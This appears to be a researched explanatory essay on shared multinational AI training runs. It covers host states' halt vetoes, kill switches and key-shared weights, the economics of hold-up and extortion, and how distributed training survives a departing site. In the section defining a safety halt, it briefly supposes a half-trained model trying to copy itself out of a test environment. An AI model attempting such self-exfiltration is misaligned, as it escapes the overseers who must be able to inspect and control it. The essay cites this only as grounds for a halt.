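# Hold-up and extortion by states that can halt a shared AI training run

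## What is a shared training run, and how could a host state stop it?

A shared training run, or shared run, is the training of one frontier AI model by several states, using computers or cryptographic keys in more than one country. A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. A host state has some of the run's computers, or a key the run needs, on its territory or under its control. A host has a halt veto if it can stop the run or keep it stopped. Some researchers who propose shared runs want members to have these vetoes to protect themselves from one another. But a government that can stop an expensive project can also ask for something in return for letting it continue.

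There is no known shared training run, so any account of how host states would behave has to rest on written proposals and partly similar cases. The closest technical precedent comes from start-ups, which have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on machines in different continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its chips. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, and no governments took part.

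### Chips, weights and checkpoints

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call the numbers that set these strengths weights, and training consists of adjusting them. The training software feeds the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, measures the error in the network's guess, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this, batch by batch, for billions or trillions of examples. The first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds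 of millions of dollars.

A training run produces the model's weights. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking the people who trained it, so arguments about who controls an AI system often become arguments about who can read its weights.

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. Developers cannot sustain this growth just by training for longer. Epoch AI argues in a separate analysis that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. After that, a developer who wants a bigger run will need more chips at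 once, possibly in more than one cluster. Developers therefore have some technical reason to train at several sites, but those sites need not be in different countries.

Hardware fails often in a cluster of this size, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the partly trained weights and the other data the algorithm needs to resume. After a crash, the operators load the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since. If a government cuts the power, the other partners can also resume the run if they have a recent checkpoint, can decrypt it, and have enough chips elsewhere.

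### Why anyone would divide a run

The main motive for sharing a training run is fear of what the finished system could do for whoever holds it. Much of this literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The faster and longer such an explosion ran, and the less it depended on outsiders, the more powerful the leading project would become relative to everyone else. Forethought does not claim to know how fast it would be, only that the evidence cannot rule out the extreme case. If that case is a realistic possibility, a government with the whole project on its soil might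 be tempted to seize it at the end. Dividing the chips and the keys makes seizure less rewarding, because a government that takes over its own data centres gets only part of the hardware and weights it cannot read.

Joint development can take other forms. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led partnership of allies that would begin with a pilot run on a cluster secure against state espionage, and might then pass the weights to licensed bodies in each member country. If all of a project's hardware sits in one country, only that country can physically halt the project. Spreading the hardware across countries weakens the state best placed to seize the system, but also increases the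 number of states that can interrupt the project.

Some people want the interruption for its own sake. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should be able to shut down several companies' systems quickly in an emergency, and raises the idea of an international switch.

### Physical, legal and cryptographic stops

The crudest way for a host state to stop a run is to cut the data centre's electricity or network link, or to post guards at the gate. None of this requires new technology. In June 2025 Texas enacted a law that lets its grid operator remotely disconnect data centres and other large users when the grid is under extreme stress, a power described as a "kill switch" in Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Utility Dive reported that the mandatory scheme covers newly connected loads of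 75 megawatts or more. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, over ten times that threshold. Texas passed the law to protect households in a winter storm, not to gain bargaining power, but it establishes remote disconnection of data centres as ordinary grid management.

A legal stop depends on the operator obeying. The host issues an order or withdraws a licence, and the company's own staff turn the machines off. In a similar case, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from its most advanced systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to both systems. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the order amounted in practice to a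 mandate to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. Access was back by 1 July, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The episode is only a partial guide to a shared run, because it involved finished models and a government dealing with a company in its own jurisdiction. But an order that singled out foreigners ended up stopping the service for everyone. A similar order would disrupt a shared run more, because the run would have foreign partners, and presumably foreign engineers, from its first day.

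With suitable chips, a host state could stop a run by withholding cryptographic approval. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes chips that begin a large job only when every party has signed it digitally, which would divide the "start switch" among governments or other overseers. It compares this to permissive action links, the locks that require several authorised people to act before anyone can use a nuclear weapon. It also discusses chips whose permission to run expires unless a regulator renews it. According to the paper, the signature scheme would make reckless action by one party harder, but could "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. The paper calls all these mechanisms highly speculative. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes tamper-proof boxes, each holding an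 AI chip and a small supervising processor, but calls them conceptual. Because the hardware is still at such an early stage, a host that wanted to stop a run today would use the grid or the law.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most concrete design for a shared run is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a research note from January 2026. Its author expects to be wrong on the specifics and, in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, admits to growing doubts about whether such a project is desirable at all. But the note gives numbers that can be used to work out who could block what.

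Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes an AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. The US began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes, and important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. The AGI project would have nine founders: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The US would get 52% of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The rest would go to other countries and investors, though companies could buy equity but not vote. Half of the computers would be in the US and half in other founding countries.

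The note adds two measures that have no counterpart in Intelsat's voting rules. The data centres have kill switches, and each founder receives part of the encrypted weights, which nobody can decrypt unless two-thirds of the founders agree. The stated purpose of both is to guard against defection by the US, such as an American takeover of the data centres once AGI exists.

The newsletter edition suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a long-established mathematical method, for the encryption. The scheme treats the decryption key as a number, chooses a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is that number, and gives each founder one other point on the curve, called a key share. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely.

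Decrypting the weights takes two-thirds of the nine founders' shares, or six, so any four founders can block it by refusing. The four Five Eyes members other than the US could do this, and so could the four chip-supply countries, though either group would hold only part of the 15% of votes that the eight smaller founders have between them. The US has 52% of the votes but only one of the nine shares, so it needs three allies to block decryption and five to achieve it.

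The note provides for "kill switches which leadership from all founding members have access to", but doesn't specify whether one leader alone could trigger a switch, or whether a switch would work on every data centre or only on those in the leader's own country. The switches can't require American consent, because they are meant to guard against an American seizure. That still leaves anything from nine separate halt vetoes to a single veto that a group of founders would have to exercise together. Forethought offers a more definite variant in the newsletter edition's footnotes, because the US might plausibly refuse the original switches. Each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own at any time if it thought that other countries were breaking the agreement. One government could then act alone, but only against its own share.

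The voting rules list major decisions such as the choice of developer, deployment, release of the weights and enforcement of the project's agreements, but not halting a run. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in the summary but not in the draft treaty in the appendix, two-thirds of the founders. If a halt is an ordinary decision, a simple majority suffices, so the US can order one by itself or vote down anyone else's. If a halt counts as enforcement, and so as a major decision, neither the US alone nor all the others together, who have at most 48% of the votes, can order one. Either way, no vote can halt a run against US wishes. Any power the other eight founders have to halt a run must therefore come from the switches, the key shares or control of their own territory, and the draft treaty provides for neither switches nor key shares.

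### Safety halt, hold-up, extortion and stalling

Suppose a host state uses such a veto to shut down the data centre, and a minister cites safety concerns. The shutdown could have at least four explanations.

A safety halt is a stop that the host makes because it believes the run is dangerous. For example, its inspectors might find the half-trained model trying to copy itself out of a test environment, and the host might cut the power until outside experts have examined the model. A shared run should allow this. Even Amodei (2026), who rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, the company he leads, would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A government could reach the same view about a run on its own soil.

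Hold-up is a demand for better terms after the partners have made investments they cannot recover elsewhere. For example, a host state might agree to a price for electricity, wait until its partners have built data centres that they cannot move, and then refuse to renew the operating permit unless its share of the profits doubles.

In extortion, the host threatens a halt that it does not want for its own sake, to win a concession in return for not carrying it out. For example, a founder that has a key share but no data centre, and expects to gain a good deal from the finished model, might say it will withhold its share unless the partners drop their tariffs on its steel. If they refuse and the run stops, this host loses along with everyone else. In hold-up, the host may be willing to see the run stop, as the host in the electricity example might prefer an empty valley to the old price. The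 two can overlap, since a host may back a demand for a better price with a threat that it would hate to carry out.

Stalling means halting or delaying the run because the delay itself benefits the host or an ally. For example, a host whose closest ally is training a rival model might ask for one environmental review after another. It makes no demand of its partners because all it wants is the delay. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power used to train frontier models doubles every 5.2 months, so a run delayed five months by reviews would be about half the scale of frontier runs when it resumed.

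These acts differ in what would end them. Good evidence that the model is safe should end a safety halt but not the other three. Payment ends hold-up and extortion, at least for a while. It should not sway a host that is truly frightened, and it will sway one that is stalling only if it exceeds what the delay is worth to that host. But partners learn what works only by trying, and motives can be mixed. A host may be honestly worried and also pleased that its ally is catching up. The American order of June 2026 illustrates how little outsiders may know about a government's reasons. It cited national security authorities, and the government had not disclosed its text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared. Bullock complained that much of the online commentary was guesswork about the administration's motives. A rule that permitted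 safety halts and forbade the rest would need some evidence of danger from outside the host's government, because the host could give the same explanation in all four cases.

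## Why can a partner demand more once the money is spent?

The sponsors of a shared training run can choose among willing host countries before they build the data centres, but afterwards they need the continued consent of the governments they chose. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists thinking mostly about factories and suppliers worked out how this loss of choice lets one partner renegotiate the deal, and how much that partner can gain.

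### Quasi-rents

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a printing press that its owner installs for one publisher at $5,500 a day. The price just covers $1,500 a day in running costs and $4,000 a day towards the cost of the machine. If the publisher left, the owner could move the press and earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent, which is what the installed press earns beyond its running costs and its value elsewhere, is therefore $3,000 a day. All of this is at risk if no other publisher would use the press where it stands. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use it there, the first can push the price down almost to $3,500, taking nearly $2,000 a day, because the owner would switch publishers if the price fell any lower.

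The publisher can do this even if the press owner had dozens of customers to choose from at the start. The economist Oliver Hart made a similar point to UBS with the example of a coal mine. Any of the country's power companies could build a plant beside the mine, but once one of them has, the mine and that company are largely stuck with each other. Another economist, Oliver Williamson, called this change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation". In a shared run, the buildings and grid connections cannot be moved, and the chips can be moved only with some delay and only if the host lets them leave the country.

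Even an enforceable contract may not protect the weaker side. Klein and colleagues pointed out that a press owner can still pressure a newspaper publisher by threatening to break the contract and remove the press, because even a few days without one cost the publisher so much. They noted that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not, and suggested that this may be because delays cost newspapers more. A frontier training run is closer to a newspaper than to a book, since a partner that wins its case after a year in court may have won only the right to finish an obsolete model.

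Hold-up does damage beyond the extra money paid, because fear of it distorts investment. A publisher may pay for standby presses it would not otherwise need, or avoid equipment that ties it to one partner. Members of a shared run might likewise build spare data centres just to strengthen their position in a later dispute.

### Why the contract leaves room for new demands

*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), argues that partners cannot agree on all the terms of a complex deal before building, because people have limited foresight and every complex contract is therefore incomplete. Partners may cooperate in ordinary times, but one may abandon the spirit of the agreement when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high. Incompleteness does little harm unless the assets are specific to the relationship, since with generic assets either side can go elsewhere.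 A treaty for a shared run would have to settle years ahead what counts as a dangerous capability and how much electricity a data centre may draw in a shortage. A host could use any gap in these terms to renegotiate.

Williamson (1985) called this behaviour opportunism and defined it as "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, objected that this makes hold-up sound like fraud. In his view, hold-up requires only a change that the contract does not cover and a partner whose concern for its reputation is too weak to stop it from taking advantage. Klein's version fits states better. A minister who announces that circumstances have changed and the old electricity price is unfair may believe it, but the other members still have to pay.

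If a contract cannot cover everything, someone has to decide what happens in the cases it leaves out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights, which are all the others. They treated owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. Giving these rights to one party strengthens its bargaining position and its incentive to invest, but weakens both for the other party. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the idea. In their model, the owner's only right is to exclude others from the asset, and the owner's bargaining power comes from that right.

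On this view, a host state is always a part-owner, because it keeps some of the right to exclude others whatever the title deeds say. Foreign partners can buy the land, the building and the chips, but they cannot buy the government's power to close a road or cut off the electricity.

Hart and Moore also doubted that partners can solve the problem by fixing profit shares in advance. If a party can refuse to cooperate later, the partners will probably bargain again over how they divide the profits, regardless of the earlier agreement. The same objection applies to the equity shares in Forethought's design, which would hold only if no founder could stop the run and ask for more.

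### One host and a $60bn model

An example with invented figures shows how large the demand could be. Suppose that a finished model would be worth $60bn, and that the partners have spent $30bn on it and must spend another $10bn to finish it. A host that has put in no money refuses to let the run continue unless they pay it. Agreement is worth $50bn to the two sides together, which is the value of the model less the cost of finishing it. The $30bn is left out because the partners cannot recover it whether or not they reach a deal.

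To predict how two sides will divide a sum like this, economists often use a rule that the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950. Each side gets its fallback plus half of what agreement adds. If agreement is worth V in total and the fallbacks are a and b, the first side gets a + ½(V − a − b). This division maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Nash reached it from a few general conditions, including that parties in identical positions should get identical amounts. Real negotiators differ in patience and skill, so the equal split is only a convenient benchmark.

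If neither side gets anything without an agreement, reaching one is worth the full $50bn, and an even split gives the host and the partners $25bn each. The partners have already spent $30bn, so they lose $5bn on a project with a net value of $20bn. Partners who foresee this loss won't start the project, and then the host gets nothing either.

The loss comes from bargaining after the money is spent. If the two sides had struck a deal before spending anything, and the deal had held, they would have split the project's net gain of $20bn and the host would have received $10bn. Each $1bn the partners spend before bargaining raises the host's payment by $0.5bn, because the project then needs $1bn less to finish and the host gets half of that saving. If the partners spend more than $20bn before bargaining, they end up worse off than if they had never joined.

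If the partners could finish the model without this host and come out with $40bn after paying the remaining costs, agreement would add only $10bn. The host would get $5bn of that, and the partners would get $45bn in total, leaving them $15bn up. The fallback reduces the quasi-rent at stake from $50bn to $10bn, and so reduces what the host can demand. Even a fallback worth just $10bn would let the partners break even. Whether they have one depends on technical matters, such as who holds a recent checkpoint and can decrypt it.

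### Four hosts

Most designs for a shared run have more than one host, and Nash's two-sided rule does not determine how several hosts would share the proceeds. Suppose the example has four hosts, none with money in the project, and no one has a fallback. If the partners who paid for the run are treated as a single party, "the project", there are five parties and $50bn to divide.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and Hart and Moore used in their model, gives each party its average contribution. If the five parties joined one at a time, each one's contribution would be what it added to what those already there could achieve. That amount can depend on the order in which they join, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. Economists have also applied it to gas-transit countries.

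If all four hosts must consent, the project and the hosts can achieve nothing until all five have joined, so the last to join adds the full $50bn. Each party is last in a fifth of the possible orders, so each gets $10bn. The project has already spent $30bn and therefore loses $20bn, compared with $5bn when only one host had a veto.

If any three hosts suffice, the project adds $50bn whenever at least three hosts have arrived before it. It comes fourth or fifth in two-fifths of the orders, so its value is $20bn. The hosts share the other $30bn, or $7.5bn each. In general, if any k of n hosts suffice, the project's share is (n − k + 1)/(n + 1). In this example, the project needs $30bn to break even, and by this measure it gets that only if two of the four hosts are enough.

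The core is the set of divisions that no group of parties could improve on for all its members by making a separate deal. It is far more favorable to the project when any three hosts suffice, because the project and three hosts can then produce the full $50bn without the fourth. They will reject any division that gives the fourth host something, since they could share that amount among themselves. The same applies to each host, so every host gets nothing and the project keeps all $50bn. When all four hosts must consent, no smaller group can produce anything. The core then contains every division that uses up the $50bn and leaves nobody with less than zero, so it doesn't help predict the outcome.

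| Case | Each host gets | The project gets | The project's result after sunk costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host, no fallback | $25bn | $25bn | −$5bn |
| One host, fallback worth $40bn | $5bn | $45bn | +$15bn |
| Four hosts, all must consent (Shapley) | $10bn | $10bn | −$20bn |
| Four hosts, any three suffice (Shapley) | $7.5bn | $20bn | −$10bn |
| Four hosts, any three suffice (core) | $0 | $50bn | +$20bn |

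The two methods give different results for the three-host rule because only the core accounts for competition between hosts. Suppose that each host asks for $7.5bn and the project signs with three of them. The fourth would get nothing, so it offers its consent for $5bn. The host it displaces then offers $4bn, and the bidding continues down to zero, which is the core's result. The Shapley value still gives each host something because, in some of the orders in which the parties could join, that host's consent is the third one needed, even though another host could have supplied it.

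Whether the core or the Shapley value is the better guide depends on how easily the project can swap one host for another. If it can do so in an afternoon and the hosts are rivals, they should expect to get very little. If a swap takes months, or close allies refuse to undercut one another, the Shapley figures are more plausible. The core's favorable result for the project also depends on the hosts acting separately. If two of the four agree to act as one, they can block the run. The other two still get nothing, but the core now includes any division of the $50bn between the project and the pair. A rule that lets the run continue without one host therefore protects the project from a single holdout but does little against two that coordinate.

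Hart and Moore gave an example of how an unnecessary veto can stop a worthwhile project. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would make a yacht cruise worth 240 to a tycoon. Any competent skipper can sail the yacht. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the tycoon split the 240 equally, and the chef's 120 covers the cost of learning. If the skipper owns it, the skipper must also agree, so the 240 is split three ways. The chef would then get only 80, which is less than the cost of learning, and so doesn't learn the cuisine. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) concludes that inessential people shouldn't be able to block the creation of value.

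Hart and Moore also proved that at most one party should have a veto over any asset, but this result does not apply directly to a shared run. The proof assumes that people invest only in their own skills, and Hart and Moore acknowledged that it may fail when people invest in physical capital. If two parties are to pay for a building that only one will own, the other has no reason to contribute, so joint ownership may work better. A shared run consists largely of physical capital that several states have paid for. Hart and Moore's model also leaves out the danger that a sole owner will turn the asset against everyone else, which is the main reason for dividing a run.

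### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

For decades, the textbook example of hold-up has been a 1920s dispute between an American carmaker and its supplier. It is a weaker example than the textbooks suggest, but still instructive.

In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy almost all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body, at cost plus 17.6%. The commitment protected Fisher, which had to invest in capacity it could not easily use for other customers. But it also made it hard for General Motors to buy elsewhere. According to Klein, Crawford and Alchian, demand for closed cars then soared, General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. By 1924 General Motors found the relationship intolerable, and in 1926 it bought Fisher.

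Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, found no evidence of any hold-up. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher Body since 1919, so in 1926 it bought only the rest. Fisher had built new plants close to General Motors' own in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint, Lansing and several other cities. By 1924 three of the Fisher brothers sat on General Motors' board and its executive committee, and Coase thought it ludicrous that such men would have sabotaged the company. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that the two companies' dealings before the merger showed trust. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, attributed the purchase mainly to managers' fear that the brothers would leave.

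Klein conceded the point about the plants but still argued that Fisher had held up General Motors. In Klein (2007), *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, and again in his later article, he placed the hold-up in 1922, when General Motors asked Fisher for plants beside its own. Fisher agreed only after General Motors promised to pay half the cost. The price formula still included the 17.6% margin, which was meant to give Fisher a return on capital, even though General Motors was now supplying part of that capital. Fisher could not have held out so profitably without the exclusive contract, which the two companies had signed to keep General Motors from holding up Fisher. Hansen (2018), a critic of the story, says Klein admitted that the hold-up he first described never happened. That is fair, though Klein still maintains that the 1922 hold-up did happen.

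The two sides now agree on most of the facts but disagree about how to interpret them. General Motors paid for plants that Fisher used. Coase thought this was normal, since in his experience customers often bought the equipment that suppliers needed for their orders, while Klein saw it as a departure from the original understanding. It is hard to say who is right without a clear record of what the parties expected in 1919, and economists have relied on the case more heavily than the evidence justifies.

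If Klein is right, Fisher Body got its money without a stoppage, and the plants were built where General Motors wanted them. Two parties with similar information have a strong reason to settle before a stoppage wastes anything. Successful hold-up may therefore leave no trace except an unusually generous contract amendment, and the hosts of a shared run that never stopped could still have been paid a great deal. Majority ownership did not protect General Motors, because for the first five years its Fisher Body shares were held in a voting trust that could act only if all four trustees agreed, and Fisher Body had named two of them. The US would be in a similar position in Forethought's project, where a majority of the votes would not let it decrypt the weights alone.

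### Why governments are harder to bind

Coase believed that opportunism is rarer than the theory implies, because a company that cheats one partner loses business with others. As a student in 1932, he visited A. O. Smith, a maker of car frames with a highly automated plant and one main customer, General Motors. The two companies worked together well for decades. But courts can also enforce a contract between two American companies, while a foreign investor in a dispute with a government may have to rely on that same government for enforcement.

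The economist Raymond Vernon described the usual result in 1971 and called it the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a mine or an oil field offers a foreign company generous terms, because the company can still go elsewhere and bears the risk of failure. Once the company has sunk its capital and the project has succeeded, the government needs the company less and the original terms look too generous. It then asks for higher taxes or a share of the ownership, or takes over the business.

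In a 2011 study, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin tested when governments nationalise oil companies. Their VoxEU column describes the 2008 version, which covers 73 nationalisations worldwide between 1960 and 2002. Governments nationalise even though private oil companies tend to be more efficient and past expropriations have reduced output. The three economists argue that this happens because nobody can enforce what would seem to be a better deal for the government, which is to leave the company in place and tax it more when prices are high. The government is both a party to that contract and its enforcer, so only its interest in future production and domestic checks on its power hold it to the deal. When the oil price is high enough, the immediate gain from seizing the company outweighs the future revenue.

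To test this, they compared the timing of expropriations with how far the oil price was from its long-run trend, and with two measures of political institutions, the limits on executive power and the level of democracy. Expropriation was more likely when prices were high and when institutions were weak. The results held when they controlled for permanent differences between countries, so the same country was more likely to expropriate when its institutions had weakened. This is better evidence than a single disputed case from Detroit, although it covers only outright seizures, not the quieter renegotiations that are closer to hold-up.

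The findings suggest both lower and higher risk for a shared run. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are all democracies with fairly strong checks on their governments, which should make them safer partners than the average oil state of the 1970s. But the run itself creates the equivalent of an oil boom, because a nearly finished model that performs well is worth far more than a plan for one. Encrypted weights are also worth less to a government that seizes them than an oil field is, so a host has more reason to demand payment instead.

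The column also gives examples of governments that applied pressure through regulators. In December 2006, Royal Dutch Shell had to sell a stake of 50% plus one share in the Sakhalin-2 field to Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, after an environmental agency threatened its licence. In August 2007, Kazakhstan suspended the Italian company Eni's development of the Kashagan field, citing environmental violations. Both governments may have had real grounds for complaint. A host state that wanted more from a shared run could similarly cite concerns about the model's safety.

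If one host succeeds in demanding more, others may try it too. Mahdavi (2014), drawing on Vernon, argued that a government has much less to lose by nationalising oil as more of its peers do it. A shared run with several hosts could be vulnerable to the same effect, since every host would see what the first one had obtained.

A host's concern for its future dealings, which Coase relied on to restrain hold-up, is also likely to be weakest near the end of a run. Klein and colleagues noted that the prospect of future business cannot keep a partner honest in the last period of a relationship, because there is none left to lose. If both sides know when that period will come, trust also fails in the period before it, and so on back to the start. Companies can reduce the problem because a good reputation is still valuable with other customers, and states have other dealings with one another that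 a hold-up would damage. But a host that expected the finished system to let its holder dominate everyone else would have little reason to worry about its reputation for the next project.

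## Can the run continue without the host that stops it?

When reputation does not restrain a host, its partners' best protection is being able to finish the model without it. In the bargaining example, a good fallback cut the payment to the host from $25bn to $5bn. Whether the partners have a fallback depends largely on how they divided the run.

Suppose a run would take 100 days on four equal sites in four countries, and one host shuts down its site on day 60, with 40 days of work left. Three sites do three-quarters as much work per day as four, so finishing takes 40 ÷ 0.75, or about 53 days. The model is about 13 days late, plus the time needed to restart. If the departing host had half the computing power, the remaining work would take 80 days. In general, if R days of work remain and the host supplied a fraction s of the computing power, its departure delays the run by R × s/(1 − s) days,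 plus the restart time.

The delay shrinks as the run proceeds. Losing the same site would delay the run by 30 days if it happened on day 10, but by only about 3 if it happened on day 90. The partners have more money at stake late in the run, but a host that supplies only computing power has less to threaten them with.

The remaining sites cannot resume the run without a recent checkpoint that they can read, and they lose more if the host leaves late in the run than if it leaves early.

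### A full copy at every site

The simplest way to train at several sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model's weights and processes a different part of each batch. The sites then average the changes they have calculated and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby data-centre buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* In May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

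The disadvantage is heavy network traffic, because the sites exchange an update for the whole model after every batch. Epoch AI estimated the requirements for a hypothetical 100-day run drawing 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km fibre network. Synchronisation would lengthen the run by at most 5%, but each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. The network would cost about $410m on land, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Such a network would be much harder to build across an ocean, so this layout suits neighbouring countries better than the nine founders in Forethought's proposal, who are spread over four continents.

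When a site disappears, standard training software stops at all the others too. The software fixes its list of participants at the start, so an exchange with a missing participant hangs and eventually ends the job (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). The operators then restart from a checkpoint, as they are used to doing. Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

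Each host in the example has the whole model, so when one leaves, the other three lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. The departing host, with a quarter of the computing power, could finish the remaining work alone in 160 days if it also had the training data and code. Under this layout, a single host has little power to extract payment but a great deal to gain from seizure.

### A model cut into parts

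Partners can instead divide the model between sites. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. A batch passes through the stages in order, and the corrections to the weights pass back in reverse. Sites usually exchange much less data this way than they would by synchronising full copies. But slow connections can make training take up to 24 times as long as in a single cluster, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026).

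If each of the four hosts holds a quarter of the layers, a host that leaves on day 60 keeps a fragment that doesn't work by itself. The other three have three-quarters of the hardware but no working model. They can resume if they have a checkpoint of the missing layers, but having one means they could already have assembled the whole model without the fourth host. Otherwise they have to retrain those layers, which might take less computing than starting again but could take much longer than 13 days.

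The start-up Pluralis Research has shown that a run of this kind can survive constant departures if many machines hold each stage. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, split into seven stages, over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics chips. Machines left 607 times. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a centralised one, and the model was nearly as good. Epoch AI reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* that such training is growing about 20-fold a year, but doubts that volunteers will assemble frontier amounts of computing power this decade. States would bring their own data centres, so that limit matters less for them.

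The Pluralis run depended on Pluralis itself, although no contributor held the whole model. The company's machines averaged the copies of each stage of the model and saved the checkpoints, so it could probably have stopped the run or assembled the model. A host's leverage can therefore be much larger than its share of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to create this kind of dependence deliberately for finished models, by having one monitored data centre do a small but crucial part of the computation, such as a single layer.

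An attacker might also leave and rejoin repeatedly to collect the stages one by one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes countering this by changing the stages over time. At intervals, one stage multiplies some of its weights by a random matrix, and the next stage multiplies some of its own by the inverse. The two changes cancel out, so the model works as before, but a stage copied before a change no longer fits one copied after it. In tests on models of about a billion parameters or fewer, making mismatched stages work together took at least 60% as much training data as training from scratch. The method slowed training by 1.6%.

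This helps less against states because Long and colleagues assume that any attacker, or group of attackers, controls a small fraction of the machines, whereas each host in the example controls a quarter. Hosts can also get a working model by pooling stages copied at the same moment.

### Sites that synchronise rarely

Google researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, in 2023. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps, often 100 or more. It then sends the total change in its weights to be averaged with the others', and all the sites continue from the result. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often cut synchronisation by a factor of up to 500.

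Synchronising rarely is not enough to make a run tolerate the loss of a site. In ordinary DiLoCo, a single failed link can abort a synchronisation (*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, 2026). *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness with a central synchroniser that waits only for a minimum number of sites, which can be as few as one, and gives the rest a short grace period. A site that returns after a long absence copies the current weights from a working site and rejoins.

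Google used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to the company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Training ran at about the same speed as in a single data centre. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism. Connections between continents can easily carry the lower rate.

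Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model of 5 billion parameters while simulating failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. Their method kept the cluster doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism that could shrink to fit the surviving chips. The two models scored 69.8 and 69.7 on text benchmarks. But the simulated chips failed at random and came back, whereas a government that withdraws would remove a quarter of the run at once, perhaps for good.

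An experiment with public supercomputers comes closer to that. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters on Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. Sites dropped out four times in a run of almost 24 hours. Each time, the run lost only the site's work on its current block of data, and the coordinator reassigned that block. LUMI and Frontier later left the run, and Snellius continued alone.

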